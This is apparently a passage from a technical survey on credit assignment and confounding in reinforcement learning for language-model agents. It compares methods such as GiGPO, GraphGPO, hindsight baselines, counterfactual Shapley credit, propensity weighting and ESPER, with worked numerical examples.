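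*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) offers a different explanation for why multi-turn training goes wrong. The researchers trained a small language model to solve math problems with a tool. Its accuracy rose, then fell below that of a model trained without the tool, while a shrinking share of its tool calls ran successfully. They prove that, within a group containing both successes and failures, the total credit on tool calls is negative whenever failed runs contain more tool-call text per turn than successful ones. Failed runs often do, because the model tends to try again after an error.

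But training can encourage tool calls even when the total is negative. The total is the pooled comparison again, now within a single task. Suppose the group's success rate is 50%, but after an error the agent succeeds 30% of the time if it retries and 20% if it gives up. Retrying gets an average credit of −0.2, and giving up gets −0.3. If the agent retries 80% of the time, the average push is still +0.016 toward retrying. This fits the researchers' observation that the rate of tool use stayed roughly stable during the decline. They also blame weighting every token equally, which gives long runs more influence, but the policy gradient is a sum over steps, so equal weighting is correct.

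The remedy raised average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 4.6 points for one small model and 3.6 for another. It combines a bonus that keeps the average credit on tool calls from going negative, a comparison of runs with and without tools on the same prompt, and extra training on tool calls from successful runs. Unlike a baseline, the bonus changes the behavior that training favors, because it goes to tool calls and not to their alternatives. The extra training may account for much of the gain, since it trains the agent directly on writing working calls.

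### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Collecting more runs reduces the credit an action gets by chance, but it often takes less compute to remove the parts of the outcome that the action could not have affected. The first part to remove is the head start, meaning any advantage the run already had before the action.

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) finds states that several runs on a task reached. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, the method groups the steps taken from each such state and gives each step its run's final reward, discounted for the number of steps remaining. It then subtracts the group's average from each value and divides by the group's standard deviation to get a step-level credit, which the trainer adds to the usual run-level credit. Suppose three runs reach the same closed cabinet. One succeeds 2 steps later, another succeeds after 10, and the third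 fails. With a discount of 5% per step, their values are 0.90, 0.60 and 0, and their credits before dividing by the standard deviation are +0.40, +0.10 and −0.50.

Discounting gives a direct route more credit than a detour, but it also penalises extra steps that make success more likely. If running a test suite raises the chance of success from 60% to 90% but takes ten more steps, testing has a discounted value of 0.9 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.54. Submitting at once is worth 0.60, so the agent learns to skip the tests.

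To count as the "same state", two situations must also match in everything that influenced the agent's choice. Suppose two agents face the same cabinet, but one has already seen the mug on the table. That memory affects both whether the agent opens the cabinet and whether it succeeds, so it confounds a direct comparison of the two actions. GiGPO largely avoids this problem because it uses the comparison only as a baseline, and the trainer still computes each action's probability from the agent's full history.

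GraphGPO, the graph-based method of Cheng and colleagues, lacks this protection. It merges all the runs on a task into one map, with states as points and actions as the links between them, and finds the shortest observed route from each state to success. An action then gets credit based on how close it brought the agent to the goal, compared with the other actions observed from the same state. A good step in a failed run can therefore earn positive credit if another run succeeded from the state it led to. States from which no run succeeded count as one unit farther from success than the farthest state that has a route.

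The proof that this ranks actions correctly assumes that the environment is deterministic. If it isn't, the shortest observed route may be short only because of luck. A risky edit that worked once in ten attempts looks as good as one that always works, and collecting more runs makes such flukes more likely to appear on the map.

Neither method helps much if states rarely repeat, as in coding, where the full text of a run is almost always unique. Li, Cao and colleagues create the repetition. They return the environment to the start of a turn, sample several alternative responses, carry each through to the end of the task and compare the rewards. All these runs share the same past, so none has a head start over the others. The researchers report improvements of 21.5% over run-level methods and 10.8% over turn-level ones. But a 64-turn run with seven alternatives at every turn requires 448 continuations,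 equivalent to about 224 complete runs.

Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, use the environment's own replies instead. Their method, EFCA, marks a step down if the reply is something like "Nothing happens" and up if it reports that an object moved. It then multiplies the step's discounted reward accordingly. If failure earns 0, though, multiplying leaves it at 0, so this helps to pick out useless steps in successful runs and does little for good steps in failed ones. Their comparison gives these success rates, in per cent, for models of two sizes, including results on WebShop, a simulated shopping site:

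| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| GiGPO | 90.9 | 94.3 | 73.8 | 78.4 |
| GraphGPO | 92.7 | 95.3 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| EFCA | 95.3 | 96.0 | 75.9 | 78.9 |

The difference between GRPO and GiGPO on ALFWorld is large. Most of the other differences are within a few points, and each result uses three random seeds. Huo and colleagues took the first three rows from the GraphGPO paper instead of rerunning those methods.

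### Hindsight baselines

Comparing actions from the same state removes the effect of differences in starting position, but not the effect of later luck. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) explains its approach with the example of Alice, who plays football with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her partner Megan is excellent and wins them the game. Alice couldn't have known how good Megan was, so the baseline assumes an average partner and an even chance of winning. The win exceeds this baseline, so an ordinary credit rule makes Alice more likely to repeat all her mistakes.

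Megan's skill is known after the game, and Alice's play did not cause it, so the baseline may take it into account. Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and the team wins 90% of games if Megan is strong and 10% if she is weak. With a strong Megan, the expected result is +0.8, so a win gives Alice's actions a credit of +0.2 instead of +1. If both kinds of partner are equally common, the variance of the credit falls from 1 to 0.36.

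As with the earlier baselines that used information the agent lacked, hindsight information must be independent of the action, given what the agent knew when it acted. Mesnard and colleagues prove that a baseline that meets this condition never increases the variance of the credit. Megan's skill meets it, but the user's reply to a clarifying question does not, because the reply reveals that the agent asked. On hard tasks in the running example, a baseline that uses the reply would predict a 30% success rate for runs with a question and 20% for runs without one. Both choices would then get an average credit of zero, so the training signal would not reflect the 10-point benefit of asking.

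Usually nobody can list in advance which later facts are safe. Mesnard and colleagues therefore train one network to summarise the whole run in a way that helps predict the reward. A second network learns to predict the action from this summary, and training penalises the first network whenever the summary makes that prediction more accurate. They tested this on a simple problem in which the agent was shown a number and had to choose the matching one. Random noise affected the reward, and after choosing, the agent received feedback that combined the number, its choice and the noise.

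As the noise grew, an ordinary policy gradient got much worse, while the hindsight method was largely unaffected. The hindsight method did worse with very little noise than with more, because its summaries still contained a slight trace of the action, and it attributed some of the reward to chance. Weakening the penalty made performance much worse. The researchers compare the extreme case, in which the agent concludes that nothing it does matters, to learned helplessness.

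A harder test had three rooms. The agent could pick up a key in the first, collect ten apples in the second, and earn 1 point in the third for opening a door with the key. In each run, the apples were randomly worth either 1 point or 10 points each, so luck could change the total by 90 points, while opening the door added only 1. A standard method with a learned baseline needed about 3 billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time. The hindsight method reached that rate much sooner.

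### Counterfactual Shapley values

The Shapley value is a way to divide a team's result among its members. It imagines the members joining one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each one the average difference it makes on joining. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, treat the steps of a run as the members:

1. Take a finished run and choose a random subset of its steps.
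2. Replay the run, drawing a fresh action from the policy at each chosen step. Reuse the recorded response of the environment wherever the state and action match the original, and simulate a new one where they don't.
3. Subtract the replay's reward from the original reward, and use the difference, with the appropriate weights, to update the credit of every step.

Suppose a run succeeded because two separate steps were both right, the policy gets each of them right half the time, and a third step did nothing. Redrawing one of the two important steps lowers the expected reward from 1 to 0.5, and redrawing the other lowers it to 0.25. Each important step therefore accounts for 0.5 if it is redrawn first and 0.25 if it is redrawn second, so its credit is the average, 0.375. The third step gets zero. The credits add up to 0.75, which is the run's reward minus the policy's average reward.

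In the main experiment, each run has 100 steps with two possible actions at each, and the first action leads to either a skill branch or a luck branch. On the skill branch, the final action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip determines the reward, and later actions have no effect. The best policy chooses the skill branch and then the right final action, which earns twice as much on average as the luck branch. Li, Lee and Bareinboim ran each method with 50 random seeds and up to 3,000 runs per seed. A method succeeded if, for 200 runs in a row, it gave the best action a probability above 0.9 at every step where the choice mattered.

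Without noise, several existing methods did as well as the new one or better. The researchers then added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every step's reward. The new method outperformed all the others, and two standard ones, REINFORCE and PPO, failed. Over 100 steps, this noise adds up to a standard deviation of nearly 30, while the skill branch is worth at most 0.5 more than the luck branch, so using independent runs to tell the branches apart would take tens of thousands of attempts. A replay that reuses recorded responses also reuses their noise, which cancels in the subtraction.

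In a related test, only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward, and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. The new method succeeded in 100% of 1,000 trials, REINFORCE in about 58% and PPO in about 5%. The researchers attribute REINFORCE's result to random drift and PPO's to clipping.

The method's credits provably give the same average update as the plain final reward, so it removes noise but not bias. It needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and each replay can take as much simulation as another full run. In the two noisy tests, the method outperformed the others with only one replay per run. On a task that required up to 25 correct steps in a row, it used 16 replays per run and needed fewer runs than the other methods, but at least as much simulation in total. All these environments are tiny compared with a software project.

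In the second step of the procedure, the researchers also assume that the luck following a changed action is independent of the luck in the original run. They need an assumption because success rates alone cannot determine what would have happened in that run if the agent had acted differently. The assumption doesn't affect the average update, but it does affect how much credit a step gets in any particular run.

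### Diagnosed errors

Someone who reads a failed run can often point to the step where it went wrong. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to diagnose its own runs in this way. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads sample runs and records each error's type, its step and an exact quotation from that step. A program rejects any report whose quotation does not appear in that step. The agent then trains on the accepted reports.

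The method, called FAULT, then assigns a weight to each type of error by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task and estimating how strongly that type is associated with failure. The weights determine a total penalty for the run, which the method divides among the steps with errors in proportion to their weights. If the penalty is 0.3 and the errors at steps 4 and 9 have weights of 1 and 0.5, step 4 loses 0.2 and step 9 loses 0.1. A cap keeps the scores of steps in successful runs above those of steps in failed ones.

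This provides a training signal even when all runs in a group pass or all fail, which happened in 59% to 64% of groups in preliminary ALFWorld runs. FAULT got a usable signal from 95% of groups, compared with 72% for GiGPO and 41% for GRPO. Zhu and colleagues also used a separate language model to mark the decisive error in each failed run, then checked how high each method ranked that step. On a scale where 1 means always first, FAULT scored 0.49, GiGPO 0.30 and a random ranking 0.27.

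On ALFWorld, FAULT raised the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter model to 91.0%, compared with 49.3% for GRPO. More than half of that gap came from the initial training on diagnoses, since GRPO reached 71.6% when it started from the same trained model. On question answering with a search engine, where runs are short, GRPO and GiGPO did better than FAULT when they also started from the model trained on diagnoses.

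The size of each penalty, however, reflects an association with failure, which may not be causal. Comparing runs of the same task holds its difficulty fixed, but not what happened earlier in the run. An agent that is already stuck will repeat searches and will probably fail, so repeated searches get a high penalty even if they do no harm. The diagnoser also knows the outcome before it lists the errors. If it looks harder for mistakes in failed runs, it will find more of them there, and the penalties will partly reflect the extra scrutiny. Checking the quotation shows that the agent took the step, not that the step caused the failure. Because the penalty depends on the action, it doesn't cancel out as a baseline would, so a wrong penalty pushes the agent in the wrong direction however many runs it collects.

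### Teams of agents

When several agents work together, one outcome has to be divided among agents as well as steps. If all of them receive the team's result, an agent that did nothing gets as much credit as the one that solved the problem. The difference reward corrects this. For agent i, it is the team's result minus the result with that agent's action replaced by a default, such as doing nothing:

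D(i) = R(all actions) − R(all actions, with agent i's replaced by the default)

Suppose agents A and B each choose one of two bugs to fix. The first is worth 10 points and the second 6, and fixing the same bug twice adds nothing. The default action is to stay idle.

| Choices | Team result | Difference reward for A | Difference reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fix the first bug | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
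| A fixes the second, B the first | 16 | 16 − 10 = 6 | 16 − 6 = 10 |
| Both fix the second bug | 6 | 6 − 6 = 0 | 6 − 6 = 0 |

When both agents fix the first bug, the shared result gives each of them 10 points, though half the work was redundant. The difference reward gives both zero, and A can gain 6 by switching, the same amount the team would gain. Agent i's gain from changing its action always equals the team's gain as long as the others' actions stay the same, because the subtracted term does not depend on what agent i did. That term is a baseline and follows the same rule as Megan's skill. Subtracting it also removes unrelated luck. If a third agent's separate project adds 0 or 20 points at random, the shared result swings by 20, but A's difference reward does not change because both of its terms contain the same amount.

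The rewards don't add up to the team's result. In the first row they total 0, although the team's result is 10, while Shapley values would give each agent 5. The rewards also don't coordinate the agents, since both might switch at once and end up in the last row. To calculate the rewards, the developer needs the result with each agent's action replaced, which usually requires a simulator or an additional run for every agent.

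The subtraction becomes harder to interpret when agents respond to one another. Suppose A contributes only a message that tells B which bug to fix. If the developer deletes the message but keeps B's recorded actions, the result stays the same and A gets zero credit, although B might have chosen badly without the message. To measure the message's full effect, the developer has to let B act again without it. Zhang treats this coupling as a separate obstacle to assigning credit and finds that only 7 of 42 methods examined in full addressed it.

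## Learning from recorded runs and from selected successes

The credit rules described so far work on runs that the learner produced, or on replays of them. New runs take a lot of compute, and developers often have thousands of old ones from human engineers, earlier agents or a stronger model. Training on these recorded runs can bring confounding back, because whoever chose the actions may have had information that the learner lacks.

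### When someone else made the choices

Suppose a developer trains a new agent on the coding tasks of the running example. The agent can't tell easy tasks from hard ones, and at first it asks a clarifying question half the time. If it trains on its own runs, it asks equally often on easy and hard tasks. Asking raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, so the average push toward asking is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.10 = +0.025 per task.

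Now suppose the developer trains the new agent on the 2,000 recorded runs as if they were its own. The agent that produced them could see difficulty and asked mostly on hard tasks. Like the trainer whose log omitted the file that revealed difficulty, the new agent gets a total of −130, or −0.065 per task, so it learns to stop asking. The developer would not notice the problem by comparing how often the two agents ask overall, because the recorded agent also asked on half of all tasks.

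The same error distorts policy evaluation. In the hockey example, suppose a coach who can't see injuries wants to estimate the value of shooting half the time when near the goal. Schulte and Poupart calculate that the observed scoring rates give this policy a value of 1/3, twice its true value of 1/6.

Imitation learning, in which a program copies a demonstrator without seeing any rewards, has a related weakness. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a program that learns to drive from drone footage of a highway. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver also reacts to. In their numerical version there are two possible actions, and the driver always picks the right one. Without the tail light, the driver's choices look random, with both actions equally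 likely. A program that perfectly copies this behavior therefore chooses at random and earns an average reward of 0.5, while the driver earns 1.

No policy could do better than 0.5 in this example without seeing the light, so part of the problem is missing information. The confounding affects what a developer would expect from the footage. Both actions succeed every time the driver takes them, so a credit rule based on the recorded outcomes would estimate a 100% success rate for each.

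Zhang and colleagues prove that copying is safe if the learner sees everything that directly drove the demonstrator's choices. Sometimes it is safe with less. If the tail light affected the outcome only through the driver's action, seeing position and speed would be enough. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an example in which the driver hears a car horn and the learner has only video. If the video shows the cars in front, behind and to the side, the learner can match the driver perfectly without the sound. In a variant where the learner has to rely on the cars in front and behind, every policy earns 0.5.

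A hidden cause can also link one action to the next. The main example in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) is a pilot who tries to fly a quadcopter straight in a steady wind. The wind keeps pushing the craft left, so in the recording, a craft already left of its course tends to go further left. A program that copies the recording learns to steer left when it is left of its course, which the pilot never meant to do. It then swerves more than the pilot did, because the real wind also pushes it. In another of the paper's examples, software assists a person's control inputs, so the recorded action mixes what the person intended with what the software added. The supervisor who added questions to an agent's runs created the same kind of mixture.

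An agent's own stored runs are normally free of confounding, but they can still mislead if the agent's inputs omit one of its earlier actions. Ashton (2021), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, built a toy problem about a dog deciding whether to wear a coat on its walk. A barometer helps predict the weather, but the dog can also press a button that makes the barometer read high without affecting the weather. The dog sees the reading but not whether it pressed the button.

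In all 10 training runs, DQN, which trains on replayed experience, wrongly learned to press the button whenever the reading was low and then go out without a coat. The on-policy method A2C found the best strategy in all 10 and earned an average of 4.15 per walk, compared with 2.05 for DQN. When the dog could see the true air pressure, neither method pressed the button. Ashton suspects that the cause is DQN's replay, which mixes genuine high readings with faked ones. Another difference may matter just as much. DQN values an action partly by the estimated value of the situation it leads to, so pressing the button gets credit for the value DQN has learned to assign to high readings.

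### Adjusting for recorded causes

If the logs record each task's difficulty, the simplest fix is the adjustment formula, which gives 60% for asking and 50% for not asking. This works even if the new agent will never see the difficulty. As before, the logs must record every common cause and include both actions at every level of difficulty.

Usually the logs contain only a stand-in for the confounder, such as a rater's guess or the length of the bug report. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested stand-ins on three simulated problems, in which the agent chose a drug dose, a price or an advertising bid. In each, a hidden trait such as the patient's sensitivity determined the best action, and the recorded decisions relied on a biased estimate of that trait. A policy that also received a noisy but unbiased measure of the trait earned an average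 reward of 0.712, compared with 0.432 for a policy without it. The measure also reduced the error in predicting rewards from the records from 0.39 to 0.20, although the predictions correlated only 0.17 with the true rewards.

The higher reward is weak evidence that adjusting for confounding helped. Both policies learned by copying recorded actions, but the better one also had the measure as an input whenever it acted. Knowing roughly how sensitive a patient is would help a doctor choose a dose even if the records had no confounding.

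Adjusting for a noisy measure of difficulty removes only part of the error. Suppose every task in the running example has a difficulty label that is right 80% of the time. Comparing only runs with the same label still makes asking look harmful, by 16.5 points instead of 26. With a label that is right 95% of the time, asking appears to help by only 0.3 points, when the true gain is 10. The remaining error comes from mislabelled tasks. Among tasks labelled hard, those that are actually easy make up 17% of the runs without a question but only 1% of the runs with one.

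### Weighting by propensity

Inverse propensity weighting corrects the comparison without using difficulty at all. The developer divides each run by the probability with which the recorded agent chose its action, so an unusual choice counts for more:

| Runs | Successes | Propensity | Successes ÷ propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with a question | 180 | 0.2 | 900 |
| Easy, without | 640 | 0.8 | 800 |
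| Hard, with a question | 240 | 0.8 | 300 |
| Hard, without | 40 | 0.2 | 200 |

After weighting, successes with a question total 1,200 out of 2,000 tasks (60%), and successes without one total 1,000 out of 2,000 (50%). To train the new agent, the developer weights each run by the new agent's probability of taking the action divided by the recorded agent's. This brings the push from −0.065 back to +0.025.

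The developer needs only the propensity, not the facts behind it, so anyone who may want to reuse an agent's runs should log the probability of each action when the agent takes it. Estimating the propensity later from what the new agent can see would not work, because the estimate would be 50% for every run. All the weights would double, and the results would again be 42% and 68%. The method also fails for actions that the recorded agent never took, and its estimates are very noisy for actions the agent rarely took.

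Long runs make the noise much worse, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every step. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies such weights to language models. Its simplest version weights each recorded answer by its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, and the paper reports strong results. But an answer to a question is short compared with an agent's run. Suppose a run contains 64 two-way choices, which the recorded agent made with even odds and the new agent makes at 60 to 40. A thousand recorded runs then give only about as much information as 80 runs by the new agent.

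Nobody knows the propensities for runs by people. A language model's developer can compute them for the model's runs, but only from the complete text the model had in context when it chose each action. If the log omits the model's private reasoning, for example, the probability of an action given the rest of the log is not the true propensity.

### Instruments

An instrument is something that changes the action, is unrelated to the hidden causes, and affects the outcome only through the action. It lets a developer estimate the action's effect without knowing the confounder or the propensities.

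Suppose a random half of the recorded runs included a reminder that the agent could ask the user questions. The agent asked on 60% of tasks with the reminder and 40% without it, and succeeded on 56% and 54%. Since the reminder was random, task difficulty can't explain the difference. A 20-point rise in questions produced a 2-point rise in success, so a question is worth 2/20, or 10 percentage points. (If the effect varied between tasks, this would be the average for the runs in which the reminder changed the agent's decision, provided it never put the agent off asking.)

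The division also magnifies errors. With 1,000 runs in each half, the 2-point difference has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the estimated effect has a standard error of 11 points. A developer who randomised the questions directly would get the same precision with one twenty-fifth as many runs. And if the reminder also made the agent more careful, raising success by 1 point independently of any questions, the estimate would be 5 points too high.

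For the quadcopter, the instrument is the craft's position a moment earlier, which helps predict the present position but cannot depend on wind that had not yet blown. Swamy and colleagues give two ways to use it. One method starts with a naive copy of the pilot and uses a simulator to regenerate each position from the one before, with fresh noise. It then trains a second copy on the regenerated positions and the recorded actions, which no longer share the same gust. The other method needs no simulator. On two simulated walking robots, both methods came close to the demonstrator's performance with enough data and clearly beat plain copying.

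These methods assume that the noise adds to the intended action and that it dies out. The longer it lasts, the further back the developer must go for an instrument, and the less the old position reveals about the present one. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) extends the approach to data that also reflect things only the demonstrator knew. In its example, an airline's pricing experts know about seasons and events that the data omit, and changing operating costs, which the experts don't know about, also affect prices. Shao and colleagues note that without the assumption of additive noise, the data can only narrow the effect to a range. The assumption seriously restricts the approach for language-model agents, because noise can't be added to a choice between asking a question and editing a file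 in the way that wind can add three degrees to a heading.

### Inferring the hidden cause

A learner can sometimes work out what it can't see. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that misses a stop sign but could infer a few moments later that the sign is there, because the other cars slow down.

da Costa Cunha and colleagues built a method called CAE-PPO on this idea. It adds a classifier to the standard method PPO. In each run of their four test problems, a hidden coin flip determined which of two options was better, which path was safe, or whether a deck held mostly high or low cards. The agent received unreliable hints about it. The classifier read the run so far and estimated the result of the flip, and both the policy and the predictor of future reward used its estimate. An "oracle" version of PPO received the true result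 instead. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Problem | Standard PPO | CAE-PPO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option | 86.7 | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| Choosing an option, with worse hints | 60.1 | 99.7 | 98.5 |
| Crossing a frozen lake | 73.5 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| Blackjack | 78.3 | 99.2 | 98.7 |
| Average | 74.7 | 98.7 | 98.6 |

CAE-PPO beat the oracle on three of the four problems, but by at most 1.2 points, which is probably chance. da Costa Cunha and colleagues attribute its large gain over standard PPO to better credit under confounding, but all three agents learned from their own runs. The coin flip could influence standard PPO's actions only through what that agent saw, so it did not confound the agent's actions with its rewards. Standard PPO did badly because it had no memory to accumulate hints. The classifier also trained on the true result of every coin flip, which recorded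 runs with a hidden cause would not contain.

Giving the learner a memory can make it perform worse when it trains on recorded runs. In the running example, 80% of the recorded questions were on hard tasks, so a question in the history is good evidence that the task is hard. A copy that can't see difficulty asks at random, so its own questions aren't evidence of difficulty. But it learned to treat every question as if the recorded agent had asked it, so after asking one it will act as if the task were probably hard. Swamy describes driving programs that begin to turn and then keep turning because they treat their own last action as if an expert had chosen it. Training on the learner's own runs fixes this because the learner then sees what follows its own actions.

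### Bounds

If none of these repairs is available, the developer can still calculate the range of possible effects. Half of the recorded runs included a question, and 42% of those succeeded. Nobody knows how the other half would have gone with a question. The success rate for asking would be 21% if they had all failed and 71% if they had all succeeded. The same calculation for not asking gives 34% to 84%. The effect of asking therefore lies between 21 − 84 = −63 points and 71 − 34 = +37 points.

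For two actions and a pass-or-fail outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so the developer can never tell from it whether an action helps. Narrowing it requires an assumption. For example, if the developer assumes that asking a question never ruins a run, the range shrinks to 0 to +37 points.

Bounds can still guide exploration. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) uses recorded runs to calculate an upper limit on how well an agent could do from each state. For each action, the calculation uses the recorded results when the demonstrator chose that action and assumes the best possible result in all other cases. For the single decision above, that gives 71% for asking and 84% for not asking, so the upper limit for the state is 84%.

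A new agent then learns from its own runs, with a bonus for moving to states with a higher limit and an equal penalty for moving back. Bonuses of this form leave the best policy unchanged, so a poor limit slows training but does not make a wrong policy optimal. This matters for the robot version, which uses several approximations and no longer guarantees a true upper limit.

Juliani and colleagues tested this on 18 simulated control problems in which the new agent lacked some sensor readings that the demonstrators had. On a scale where an agent without bonuses scores 1, the new agent averaged 1.29, with a median of 1.09. Two methods that computed bonuses from the same records but ignored confounding averaged 0.85 and 0.96, which is worse than using no bonuses. An agent with a memory and no recorded data averaged 1.93, with a median of 0.89, because it did far better on a few problems and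 worse on many others. The bonuses would do little for a language model that GRPO trains on whole-run rewards because, as Juliani and colleagues point out, they largely cancel when a method adds up rewards over many steps.

### Keeping only the successes

Many developers skip these repairs and use supervised fine-tuning instead, discarding the failed runs and training the model to imitate the rest. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as well-known examples, which usually train on the model's own runs.

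For pass-or-fail outcomes, there is a simple formula for the result. If the model imitates the successes perfectly, its new probability of taking action a on input x is the share of a among the successes on x:

new π(a | x) ∝ old π(a | x) × P(success | a, x)

An action that succeeds more often than average on that input becomes more likely, and one that succeeds less often becomes less likely. In the running example, questions appear in 240 of the 280 successes on hard tasks, so an agent that can see difficulty goes from asking on 80% of hard tasks to asking on 86%. On easy tasks, questions appear in 180 of the 820 successes, and the agent goes from 20% to 22%. Both changes are in the right direction. A log of successes alone can't show whether asking helps, but comparing it with the agent's original rate of asking can. If the share of successes with questions is higher than that rate, questions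 must have helped.

Each round of sampling and imitation multiplies the odds of asking by the ratio of the two success rates, which is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 on hard tasks and 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 on easy ones. With fresh runs each round, the agent asks 97% of the time on hard tasks after five rounds, but it takes 12 rounds to pass 50% on easy ones. Repeated training on the same successes never raises the rate of asking above its first-round level, which is 86% on hard tasks and 22% on easy ones.

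The formula applies only when the runs come from a policy with the same inputs as the learner. The new agent can't see difficulty, and 420 of the 1,100 recorded successes contain a question, so imitating them lowers its rate of asking from 50% to 38%. Filtering its own runs for successes would have raised the rate to 55%. Discarding failures therefore doesn't cause the confounding or remove it.

Confounding can also enter through the way a developer obtains successes. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses "enrichment", in which the developer draws runs from an altered sampling process instead of directly from the model. Without a correction for the altered probabilities, reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards is equivalent, up to a scale factor, to fine-tuning on the successes. Suppose the developer alters the sampling by adding a hint that names the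 faulty file, then deletes the hint from the text before training. The hinted agent goes straight to the file and succeeds. The model trained on these runs learns to skip the search, even though it cannot tell which file is faulty without the hint.

Failures contain information too, but recorded failures are dangerous to train on. A run's log-probability has no lower limit, so a trainer that keeps reducing the probability of the same recorded failures can improve its objective indefinitely while ruining the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* explains that training on successes alone is stable because its objective has a maximum.

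Imitating successes is also a cautious approximation to reinforcement learning. Let u be a run's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the recorded one. The new policy's average reward is the average of u × R over the recorded runs. Since u is never less than 1 + log u, the average of R × (1 + log u) is a lower bound on that reward, and raising this bound means imitating the successes. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives this bound. u and 1 + log u are equal at u = 1, but the gap grows quickly as u moves away from 1. For a run that has become a tenth as likely, u is 0.1 and 1 + log u is about −1.3.

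*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a remedy by Qin and Springenberg, who tighten the bound by weighting each run by u, which they keep between 0.2 and 1.8. The weight corrects for the difference between two policies that see the same things. If the developer computes u from what the new agent can see, u equals 1 for every run in the running example, and the push stays at −0.065.

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses the missing baseline instead. Standard fine-tuning gives every correct solution a weight of 1, even on problems the model already solves. The paper subtracts the model's current success rate, so a solution counts 0.1 on a problem the model solves 90% of the time and 0.9 on one it solves 10% of the time. With on-policy data, subtracting a baseline reduces noise without changing the average update. Here the solutions are fixed and all correct, so the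 subtraction does change the average update, by changing how much each problem counts. This may well be useful, but it doesn't correct any action's credit for hidden causes.

### Luck in graded returns

Selecting successes works less well when outcomes can take more than two values. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 5 or gamble, with a 20% chance of 10 and an 80% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth 2 on average. If a developer keeps only the runs that earned 10, all of them will be gambles, and an agent trained on them will always gamble.

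The error in this example comes from selecting runs by their outcome, which hides the 80% of gambles that failed. The action and the outcome have no common cause. The agent learns to maximize its chance of passing the filter, which is also the goal when rewards are pass-or-fail. With graded rewards, the action it learns to favor depends on the threshold. Keeping every run that earned at least 5 would favor the sure reward by 5 to 1. Weighting runs by their reward, without a threshold, would favor it by 5 to 2.

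In the early 2020s, this error affected a popular family of methods for learning from recorded runs. A return-conditioned policy, such as the Decision Transformer, learns to predict the next action from the current state and the total reward the run went on to earn. The developer then specifies a high total, and the policy takes the actions that usually preceded such totals in the records.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, explain why this fails when luck affects the outcome. In their gambling example, one action always earns 1, and another earns 1 half the time but has an average reward of −2.5. The records contain both equally often, so a policy asked for a reward of 1 takes the gamble a third of the time. Its average reward is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17, and more data would not help. They prove that such a policy reliably achieves a goal only if selecting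 runs by that goal leaves the probabilities in the environment unchanged. Selecting the runs that earned 1 breaks this condition, because the gamble always succeeded in those runs.

Their remedy, ESPER, has three stages:

1. Sort the recorded runs into groups. One network tries to predict the environment's next response from a run's group, and training penalises the grouping if that helps. The groups must still be informative about the agent's actions.
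2. Calculate the average reward of each group.
3. Train the policy to predict actions from the state and this average, instead of from the reward that the run happened to earn.

With the sure 5 and the gamble, the runs would ideally fall into two groups with average rewards of 5 and 2. An agent asked for 5 then takes the sure reward. The hindsight method of Mesnard and colleagues does the opposite, keeping luck in its summary of a run and removing the action.

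On the gambling problem, ESPER earned the maximum of 1.0 and the return-conditioned policy earned −0.02. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 and the return-conditioned policy scored 0.57, even with twenty times as much data. CQL, a method that estimates the value of each action, also got 1.0 on gambling and scored 0.70 on 2048. At Connect Four, ESPER scored 0.99. Paster and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the return-conditioned policy in that game, with 0.8 in a table and at most 0.2 in the text. They acknowledge that ESPER needs a good model of the environment and that its results vary with how the grouping turns out. ESPER also assumes that the records contain everything the recorded agent acted on, so it removes the effect of luck but not confounding.

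### Recorded runs first, fresh runs afterwards

Recent methods for language models mostly fine-tune on correct or successful examples and then continue with reinforcement learning on the model's own runs, instead of conditioning on a particular return. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* designs its weights for this sequence, and Bareinboim and colleagues study the general problem as offline-to-online learning.

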